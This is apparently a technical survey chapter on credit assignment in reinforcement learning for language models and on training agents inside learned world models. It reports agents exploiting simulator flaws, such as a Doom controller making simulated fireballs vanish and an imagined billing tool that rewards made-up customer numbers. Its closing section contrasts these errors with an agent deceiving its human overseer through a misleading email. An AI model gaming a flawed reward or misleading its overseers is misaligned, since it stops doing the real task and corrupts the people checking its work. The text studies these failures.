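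AlphaGo chose its moves by exploring a tree of possible continuations. When the search reached a new position $s$, AlphaGo evaluated it in two ways. A value network predicted the winner, and a fast but weak policy played the game out to a result $z$. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, combined the two:

$$V(s) = (1-\lambda)\,v(s) + \lambda z$$

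When AlphaGo gave equal weight to its value network's predictions and the results of played-out games ($\lambda = 0.5$), it won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. The network approximated the results of games between strong players, while the played-out games gave exact results for weak players. The two methods therefore made different errors, which averaging reduced.

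AlphaGo used this mixture only to choose moves, and its value network learned from final results alone. At first, the network was trained on whole games and memorised their results, because all the positions in a game share one result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game, after which the errors were 0.226 and 0.234 respectively.

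AlphaZero, a successor that learned by playing against itself, also trained its value network on final results. *A0C* (2018) describes this target as unbiased but highly variable, and *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds that the scarcity of independent results can slow learning. An alternative target is the value that the search computed for each position, which is a forecast. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers (2021) found in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* that three such targets led to better play and faster training than final results did in Connect-Four and Breakthrough, two simpler board games.

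Chess programmers have also tried training networks on search values rather than only on game results. In *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (2018), Cyanogenoid, a developer of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, compared this to having one network learn from another. A network trained this way can learn the search's mistakes, which may be a reason to keep some weight on game results. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is trained mainly on game results, with a small share of the search value blended in.

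### How PPO and GRPO assign credit

A language model that answers a mathematics problem usually gets one reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. PPO turns this into credit for individual tokens as follows:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of problems.
2. At each token, the critic predicts the final reward from the text so far.
3. Generalized advantage estimation combines these predictions with the actual reward to give each token an advantage $\hat{A}_t$.
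4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The critic adjusts its predictions toward the rewards that followed.

To keep the model from changing too much at once, the fourth step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. If $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is nothing to gain from making a good token more than 1.2 times as likely as before.

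The critic is typically a second copy of the language model, so it takes a lot of memory. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) explain in *GRPO-λ* that the critic also still has to learn how often the language model will succeed, while the model can already solve many problems when this training begins. GRPO avoids both difficulties by replacing the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same problem.

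Suppose a model answers a problem four times and only the first is correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.43, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on training.

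Now suppose the correct answer begins with a false start, then corrects it, and ends with a routine calculation. A critic puts the chance of success at 0.25 before the answer begins, 0.10 after the false start and 0.80 after the correction. This table shows the credit for each passage, leaving out the division by the standard deviation:

| Passage | GRPO | PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | PPO, $\lambda = 0$ |
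|---|---|---|---|
| False start | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Correction | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Routine calculation | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the critic provides only a *baseline*, a number that training subtracts from the observed reward. Training then penalises the false start only on average, over many answers. At $\lambda = 0$, training penalises it immediately if the critic is accurate.

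GRPO's average is also a baseline, but it estimates the chance of success only before the first token, as Parthasarathi and colleagues point out. Using it for later tokens doesn't bias the average update, though it can make updates noisier. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra noise grows with the square of the gap between the baseline used and the best baseline, which is usually close to the true chance of success. After the false start in the example, the group average is off by 0.15, while a baseline of zero would be off by only 0.10. Jiang, Li and colleagues also found that the typical gap grew as the agent took more turns in a search task. VinePPO closes the gap by sampling new continuations from points within the answer, but this takes much more computation.

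### Batch size and task length

Larger batches of attempts make updates less noisy but don't remove the bias from a critic's errors, so GRPO should catch up with PPO as batches grow. Wei, Pu and colleagues tested this in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), using more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

They measure how closely an update points in the ideal direction by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match. For a batch of $B$ attempts, its average is approximately

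$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the match that an unlimited batch would reach and $\nu$ measures the noise. As an invented example, let PPO have $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.29. With 10,000, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO 0.91. They are equal at about 2,100 attempts.

Wei and colleagues varied PPO's reliance on the critic through a setting that adjusts $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of the task:

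$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

In a long task, the observed reward then gets a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the credit for the first action, and the critic's forecasts make up the rest. That weight is almost 0 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 14% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 51% for $\alpha = 1.5$.

The language-model tasks were mathematics problems and jobs on a computer's command line that could take 64 turns. The researchers also used two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run (HalfCheetah), with the reward at the end. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead, or from which PPO had lost its lead and the two finished level:

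| Task | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
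| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Command line | – | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

On the command line, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. Heavy reliance on the critic became a disadvantage first, as the formula predicts. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of the version with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size, so a critic used only as a baseline was as useful as one whose forecasts replaced part of the reward.

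Longer tasks favoured the critic. With $\alpha = 0.1$, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 on the pendulum task at 5 steps, 256 at 25 steps and 65,536 at 200 steps. Wei and colleagues also measured the noise directly in HalfCheetah, where GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 at 5 steps to 4,032 at 200. The two language-model tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of length.

Which method is better can depend on how much compute each one needs. On command-line tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the compute, an estimated 91 GPU hours compared with 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less compute. A critic is therefore most useful when each attempt takes a lot of compute and the budget allows few attempts.

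The language-model results probably overstate what an ordinary critic can do. The researchers trained each critic before the main training and gave it information hidden from the agent, such as the correct answer or the tests used to grade the work. The command-line results also come from a single training run per setting.

### Bad critics and better-informed ones

A trainer can check a critic's forecasts against the results as they come in. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, do this with the *explained variance*,

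$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - \hat{V})}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the observed return and $\hat{V}$ the critic's forecast. If it is positive, the forecasts make a better baseline than the group's average. Otherwise they add noise, and the method switches to the average. For the four answers above, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, forecasts of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 give an explained variance of 0.77. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 give −0.89, so the trainer would ignore them.

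When Pan and colleagues trained a model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 training steps. In another experiment, they added random noise to a well-trained critic. The agent's performance fell as the noise increased, which shows that a bad critic does real harm. These were the best success rates each method reached during training:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | Switching |
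|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake, a grid game with unpredictable moves | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

The proof behind the method guarantees only that the advantage estimates will be no noisier than with the better of the two baselines at each step. It doesn't imply that switching will nearly double PPO's success rate on Sokoban. Each figure comes from 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and picking the best point in training tends to inflate every method's results. The small gain in mathematics is therefore less certain than the large one in Sokoban.

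Another approach is to give the critic information that the agent doesn't have. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) does this with, for example, the completed grid of a Sudoku puzzle. This makes it much easier to predict whether a partly filled grid will lead to a solution. The critic provides only a baseline, so the extra information reduces noise without changing what the agent is rewarded for.

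The critic must not be given the outcome of the current attempt, because it could then forecast every reward exactly, and subtracting the forecast would leave nothing to learn from. It can be given other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. In a task of predicting a program's input or output, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, while one given the three other attempts did better than both. Critics with more information did better in all four of the researchers' comparisons, with the largest gain in Sudoku, but each comparison used only two or three training runs.

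Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which mixes the critic's forecast with the group average instead of switching between them. It sets the proportions by how well the mixture predicts the observed rewards. They report that TETHER does better than an ordinary critic and at least about as well as GRPO.

### Judging single steps

Scoring individual steps shows more directly which ones deserve credit. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and other researchers at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers to school mathematics problems. Both led to similar numbers of correct answers, but the model needed step feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to get the reasoning right as well. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and co-authors at OpenAI had people label the steps of many solutions to create the PRM800K dataset. A reward model trained on these labels picked out correct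 solutions better than one trained on final results.

Human labels are expensive, so other researchers turned to the rollout scores described earlier, which measure how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites a study that found these labels often worse than human ones and combined the two kinds to improve them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compares many step judges on ProcessBench, a test that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one:

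| Starting model | Source of the training labels | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rollouts | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | No further training | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rollouts, using the *SCAN* method | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Final results, judge gives scores only | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Final results, judge reasons in writing first | 77.7 |

The paper's own method, in the last row, used only 3,200 solutions, while the judge in the row above used 197,000. Neither method used step labels. How the judge used the results seems to have mattered more than how many it had. On agent tasks, the paper's method raised the score only from 42.5 to 45.0. This fits the paper's theory, because a wrong step in such a task doesn't always decide the result.

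### Sharing out an observed result

A good step judge can still be a poor source of reward, as the ten pleasantries and the video-editing agent showed. Several methods from 2026 therefore use judgements about steps only to divide up a result that someone has observed. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, start with an attempt's GRPO advantage $A$ and give turn $t$ the credit

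$$A\,w_t, \qquad 1-\epsilon_w \le w_t \le 1+\epsilon_w, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_t w_t = 1,$$

where $\epsilon_w$ is less than 1. For example, if $A = 1.2$ and the weights for three turns are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7, the credits are 1.56, 1.20 and 0.84. They still average 1.2, and no turn in a successful attempt can receive a penalty.

To set the weights, a language model extracts advice from other successful attempts at the same task. The agent's own model then computes how likely each action was with and without this advice. If the advice makes an action more likely, that action gets more of the credit in a successful attempt and less of the blame in a failed one.

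Across three sets of tasks and three small models, this method beat GRPO by an average of 10.6 points. The gain was 27.4 points for the smallest model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, but only 1.2 points for the largest model on questions that required searching. Another method trains directly on the model's preferences after it has seen extra information, without using the result as a reward. On the search questions, this second method reduced one model's accuracy from 31.7% before training to 0.0%, while GRPO raised it to 36.4%.

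Other methods ask which actions look important once the result is known. If the result is either success or failure, a simple identity connects hindsight to the action's value:

$$\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \frac{P(a \mid s,\ \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose the renewal assistant sends the careful and the clumsy email equally often, and the careful one succeeds 60% of the time and the clumsy one 40%. Half of all emails then succeed. Careful emails make up 60% of the successes but 50% of all emails, so they are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as common among successes as they are overall. Multiplying 1.2 by the average success rate of 0.5 recovers the careful email's value of 0.6.

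Counting like this requires the same action to come up many times, but a language model rarely writes the same message twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat messages with similar meanings as nearly the same action. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) instead has the model estimate how likely each action was, first from the information available at the time and then with the final result added to its prompt. The ratio of the two estimates determines how much of the reward the action gets.

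With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method succeeded on 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.4% of WebShop tasks. The best of the other methods they list scored 3.6 points lower on ALFWorld and 0.8 lower on WebShop, but those figures come from other papers, so differences in set-up could account for some of the gap. Chakrabarti and Indurthi also caution that the ratio doesn't measure what an action caused. A model may assign an action a higher probability when given a successful outcome simply because that action often appears in successful attempts.

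### Training on the gap between forecast and result

A wrong forecast can be useful for training. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model writes down the pitfalls it expects before it attempts a task. A copy of the model that can see the finished attempt and the correct answer then evaluates the same text, and training moves the original forecast toward the copy's version. This works even when every attempt in a group fails. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, 98% of groups failed completely. Ordinary training ended with a success rate of 0%, while training with the added forecasts reached 60.6%. Some of that gain may come from the correct answers, which contain much more information than a reward of 0.

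Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, ask a model to forecast whether its own action will succeed and give more weight to attempts where it was wrong. Their argument starts from the uncertainty that remains after an action. Let $y$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $c$ be information that the scorer has but the agent lacks. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid s,a,c)\,\big|\,s,a\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid s,a,c]\,\big|\,s,a\big).$$

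The first term is the variance that remains even when $c$ is known, and the second is the variance that knowing $c$ would remove. Suppose the careful email gets a yes from 90% of customers with money to spare and 30% of the others, and the two groups are equally large. The overall rate is 60% and the total variance is 0.24. Chance within the groups accounts for 0.15 of this, and not knowing the customer's group accounts for the other 0.09.

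The forecast comes from the same model under a different prompt, which shows it the task and its action but not the result. It answers that the action will succeed, that it will fail, or that it is unsure. A definite forecast leads to one of four kinds of attempt:

| Kind of attempt | Forecast | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident success | Success | Success | 1 |
| Overconfident failure | Success | Failure | $1+\alpha$ |
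| Underconfident success | Failure | Success | $1+\alpha$ |
| Aware failure | Failure | Failure | 1 |

The weight multiplies the update the attempt would otherwise produce, and $\alpha$ is normally 1. The observed result still determines whether that update rewards or penalises the action.

The decomposition doesn't fully justify this rule. A forecast for a particular attempt may be wrong because of missing information, poor forecasting or bad luck, and the rule treats all three alike. When luck matters, the rule can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose the careful email succeeds 60% of the time and the clumsy one 40%, the assistant forecasts the more likely result for each, and training subtracts a baseline of 0.5 from each result. Without reweighting, the careful email has an average advantage of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the clumsy one has −0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the careful email's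 failures and the clumsy email's successes count double, so the averages become −0.1 and 0.1, and training favours the clumsy email. A forecast of "unsure" would avoid this, and the problem doesn't arise when each answer is definitely right or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on science questions and on choosing software tools, where an automatic checker marks each answer. They added it to a training method called SDPO, which teaches a model to act as it would have acted with the feedback in view. As controls, they gave the extra weight to randomly chosen attempts or to all failures. The overconfidence figures show what share of the attempts that the model expected to succeed actually failed, over the last five training steps:

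| Training | Science: accuracy | Science: overconfidence | Tools: accuracy | Tools: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO alone | 63.0% | 34.2% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Extra weight at random | 65.4% | 33.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| Extra weight on all failures | 65.1% | 25.0% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Prospective Hindsight, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 65.7% | 20.9% | 57.3% | 36.2% |
| Prospective Hindsight, $\alpha = 1$ | 64.0% | 23.9% | 58.2% | 33.6% |
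| Prospective Hindsight, $\alpha = 2$ | 65.8% | 24.9% | 58.2% | 38.2% |

Random reweighting improved accuracy about as much as Prospective Hindsight did, so the gain can't be credited to the forecasts. The reduction in overconfidence on the science questions is more convincing evidence that the forecasts helped, since random weights left overconfidence almost unchanged, but putting extra weight on all failures achieved most of that reduction without any forecast. In the tool task, random weights worked about as well as Prospective Hindsight with $\alpha = 0.5$ and better than Prospective Hindsight with $\alpha = 2$.

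The gains were larger for a personal assistant that held conversations with a simulated user. At $\alpha = 1$, adding the method to SDPO raised the average score from 54.0 to 69.3, and adding it to GRPO raised the score by 7.2 points. Overconfidence fell from 15.9% to 2.6% with SDPO and from 5.3% to 3.1% with GRPO. The assistant's most common forecasting error was to predict failure and then succeed, the reverse of the pattern in the single-answer tasks. The researchers ran the random control only on the single-answer tasks, so it is unknown how much of the assistant's improvement came from the forecasts.

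A low overconfidence rate can also be misleading. With GRPO and $\alpha = 2$, the rate fell to 2.5%, largely because the model had begun to predict failure almost every time.

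## Training agents inside a learned simulator

A world model predicts the consequences of an agent's actions, such as the next video frame or a website's reply, whereas a critic predicts only a single number, the return. An agent can therefore practise inside a world model without acting in the real environment, and all the reward it earns there is for predicted consequences. Developers use this method where real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous, as they often are with robots.

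### The loop

Training usually goes like this:

1. A person or an early version of the agent acts in the real environment, and software records the states, actions and results.
2. Engineers fit a world model to these recordings, and often a reward model that judges whether a predicted state counts as success.
3. The agent acts inside the world model, which produces imagined rollouts.
4. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO or GRPO updates the policy on the imagined rewards.
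5. The engineers test the new policy in the real environment, and can add what happens there to the recordings.

Write $J(\pi)$ for the real expected return of policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected return inside the model. Then

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi),$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the model's error about that policy. Training raises $\hat J$, and it makes no difference to the algorithm whether the increase comes from $J$ or from $e$. Suppose ten policies are all worth 0.5, and the model's errors about them are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy that looks best will score about 0.65 on average. With a thousand such policies, the best-looking one scores about 0.82. The model isn't optimistic overall, but choosing the highest score selects its most optimistic mistakes. In practice the mistakes are also largest in states that the recordings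 don't cover, so training can lead the agent there.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it puts two policies in the wrong order, so that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

The paper proves that when there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, a model reverses the order of at least one pair of policies unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or rates them all the same. A designer therefore can't build a crude but safe model that fails to tell only some policies apart and never reverses a pair. The proof doesn't imply that training will find a reversed pair, or that the reversal will be large enough to matter.

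### Fireballs that never come

The best-known example is an experiment in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random, then trained a neural network on them to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the agent would die. They trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely in the game as simulated by the network, then moved it to the real game.

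In early runs, the controller discovered movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. If a fireball started to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in Doom. The controller received the network's internal memory as input, which made such flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as an agent exploiting its model instead of playing the game.

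Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator noisier. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction, and a trick that depends on one particular prediction works less reliably when predictions vary. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games. The figures after ± show how much scores varied from game to game:

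| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored near the maximum. This result therefore shows that the simulator was broken more than that the agent had found a clever way to exploit it. The agent trained at this temperature did slightly worse in the real game than random movement. At 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the agent did better in the real game than in training.

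The simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so a developer who saw only those scores would have chosen 0.10. Finding that 1.15 was best required playing the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber also expected that random play would not provide good enough data for harder environments, where an agent can reach much of the world only after learning some skill. They recommended repeating the loop for those environments.

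### Short rollouts and cautious models

Small errors grow with the length of a rollout, partly because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If every step had an independent 1% chance of taking the rollout permanently off course, 90% of 10-step rollouts would stay on course, but only 61% of 50-step rollouts and 13% of 200-step rollouts. The agent's learning adds to the problem, since a changed policy visits states that are rare in the data collected with the old policy.

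*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any set of next states. A reversal counts as serious if one policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model. There are no serious reversals as long as

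$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a model with 1% error is safe for 11 steps, and one with 0.01% error is safe for 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many models will do better.

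The simplest precaution is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) compared rollout lengths on simulated robots. Its model was accurate enough to predict 200 steps, yet rollouts of that length trained worse policies than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. Single-step rollouts were surprisingly hard to beat. With short rollouts, a hopping robot's returns in the model correlated closely with its returns in the actual environment, so there was little sign that the policy was exploiting the model's errors.

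An agent that stops after a few imagined steps still needs an estimate of the rewards that would follow. A critic usually supplies this estimate, as in an n-step return. Shorter rollouts therefore reduce the error introduced by the world model but make the agent rely more on the critic.

Another precaution is to fit several models to the same recordings. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so a trainer can subtract a penalty for disagreement from the imagined reward. Suppose the models predict an average reward of 0.6 for a familiar way of grasping a cup, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.9 for an unfamiliar way, with a spread of 0.5. After subtracting the spread, the familiar grasp scores 0.55 and the unfamiliar one 0.4. A 2020 method called MOReL is stricter and sends the agent to a dead end whenever it reaches a situation where the model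 is too uncertain. Both approaches discourage unfamiliar actions that would have worked. They also miss any mistake that all the models share, which might happen if the recordings included no failed grasps.

Replanning also helps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short way ahead in its model, takes one step and plans again. On a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual returns stayed close over thirty test episodes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose value the simulator predicts least accurately.

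### Diamonds from recordings

The Dreamer agents, a series that Danijar Hafner and collaborators began in 2020, learn from rollouts generated by a learned simulator. The third version, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), kept collecting real experience while it trained. In the video game Minecraft, where finding a diamond requires first obtaining a long series of tools and materials, this version found diamonds in 0.4% of episodes after 100 million steps in the game.

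*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. It first learned to imitate the players, then improved through reinforcement learning inside its world model. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that imitated the same players, starting from a pretrained vision-language model, made the pickaxe in 11%. Training in the world model helped more with the harder milestones. The diamond rate is still low, since an experienced human player needs about 20 minutes on average to find one.

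To measure the simulator's accuracy, the researchers had a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator they tested. However, Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play to predict what happens next, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Several design choices limit how much the policy can exploit the simulator. Imagined rollouts start from recorded moments, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates people. Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on a random sample of the recordings, without the extra successful clips they used to train the policy, because those clips would have made it predict success too often. Murphy credits the agent's success to a more expressive model and more varied data than earlier versions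 had, though simulation is slower.

### Robots that practise in generated video

Many robots now run on *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers first train these models to imitate demonstrations. They can then improve the models further without wearing out a robot, using a video generator to predict what the cameras would show after each movement and a second model to classify the generated video as a success or failure.

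Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a robot arm's policy this way. Their video generator had already learned from a large collection of robot recordings, so this stage needed no new ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged each imagined attempt. For comparison, they also trained the policy in a conventional simulator whose physics and objects people had programmed. The table shows success rates on a real robot, from 50 attempts per task for the policy trained in generated video:

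| Task | Imitation only | Conventional simulator | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The conventional simulator included copies of these four tasks, but the training in generated video did not. Success inside the video model rose from 58% to 74% on a different set of held-out tasks. Because the tasks differ, the two sets of scores can't show whether the policy exploited the simulator. Refining the video model with about 100 real attempts per task raised success at closing the drawer to 95%. Training from only a picture of the test scene raised it to 100%, but the policy generally got worse at other tasks.

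Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, compared a policy's success inside a video model with its success in LIBERO, a conventional simulator that stood in for the real world. During training, success inside the video model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap narrowed after they retrained the video model on attempts by the improved policy.

The source of the extra data mattered more than the amount. On two sets of tasks, a video model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy led to a success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. On two real robots, with three tasks each, the full method raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on one and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the other.

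A sequel by the same group compares imagined with actual consequences more directly. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, trained policies for two tasks in RoboTwin, another conventional simulator that played the part of reality:

| Training | Adjust a bottle | Click a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Actual results, limited experience | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| Imagined results, same limit | 91.8% | 93.8% |
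| Actual results, no limit on experience | 94.5% | 98.8% |

When experience was scarce, agents learned better from a simulator built with that experience than from the experience directly. With unlimited experience, they learned best from actual results, as we would expect from the tradeoff between bias and variance.

The group then moved to real robots. They built one video model from 120 real attempts at each of six tasks and trained a single policy in it. The policy's average success rate rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, or from 47 to 67 successes in 120 trials. Before this training, they had run two policies on each of three tasks, 120 times in the model and 120 times on the robot, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the success rates. This is encouraging, but the correlation rests on six points and may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. The policies also had not yet trained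 in this model, so the result can't rule out that a policy would learn to exploit the model's errors during training.

Long tasks remained difficult. Packing a phone into a box took about 700 steps in four stages. Rollouts from the beginning increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages, and in some of them objects drifted or disappeared. Starting each rollout from a recorded moment at the beginning of a stage made the estimates more accurate. With practice divided equally among the stages, success rose from 30% after imitation to 75%, compared with 50% for rollouts that covered the whole task. But short rollouts alone weren't enough. When the researchers started rollouts at the stages in proportion to how often full attempts reached them, success fell to 20%, mostly because of failures in the last stage. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the exact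 differences are uncertain.

One reason learned simulators predict success too often is their training data. *VLAW* (2026) notes that robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, from which a video model can learn that a gripper closing near a cup always lifts it. The paper adds real attempts by the current policy, including failures, to the training data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) focuses on attempts that almost succeed, which video models predict poorly, and alternates between improving the model and improving the policy.

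### Simulated websites and tools

An agent that uses websites or software tools can also practise in a simulator, where a language model reads the agent's action and writes what the site or tool would have returned. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) does this without access to the real tools, so engineers don't have to build a test environment for every application. One method expands a small set of examples into a much larger one for the agent to imitate, and a second trains the agent by reinforcement learning on the simulated replies.

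DreamGym, described in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), has a model reason about what an action would change before writing the next state. To guide each prediction, DreamGym looks up similar cases in a store that starts with existing recordings and grows with trajectories from training. These additions give the simulator examples of what the agent now does. Unlike the robot researchers' fresh attempts, however, they can't correct the simulator's mistakes unless they come from the real site.

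A language model simulating a tool is likely to make different mistakes from a video model. Suppose the renewal assistant queries a billing tool with a customer number that doesn't exist. The real tool returns an error, but a language model might write a plausible customer record, and the assistant would learn that made-up numbers work. A high score in simulation would then partly reflect how often the simulator lets mistakes pass. Running the same agent on the real tool would expose the problem immediately, so a simulated score means little without a reported score from the real tool to compare it with.

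### Simulators and overseers

In these studies, the imagined and real rewards are meant to measure the same thing, and the outcome, such as whether a drawer is shut, is easy to check. Researchers can therefore measure how much a policy can train on forecasts before they become inaccurate, and how much new data is needed to correct them. This is hard to do when the reward is human approval, because the true value of an action may stay unknown for years.

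The same feature limits what the studies can show about deception. A world model makes errors where it lacks data, and more recordings of real fireballs would have corrected the one for Doom. When a person believes a misleading email, the agent's writing caused the error, and collecting more ratings from people who believe the email would only confirm it. The world model also stays fixed while the policy trains on it, so the agent can find its errors but not add to them, whereas an overseer's beliefs can change with every message.

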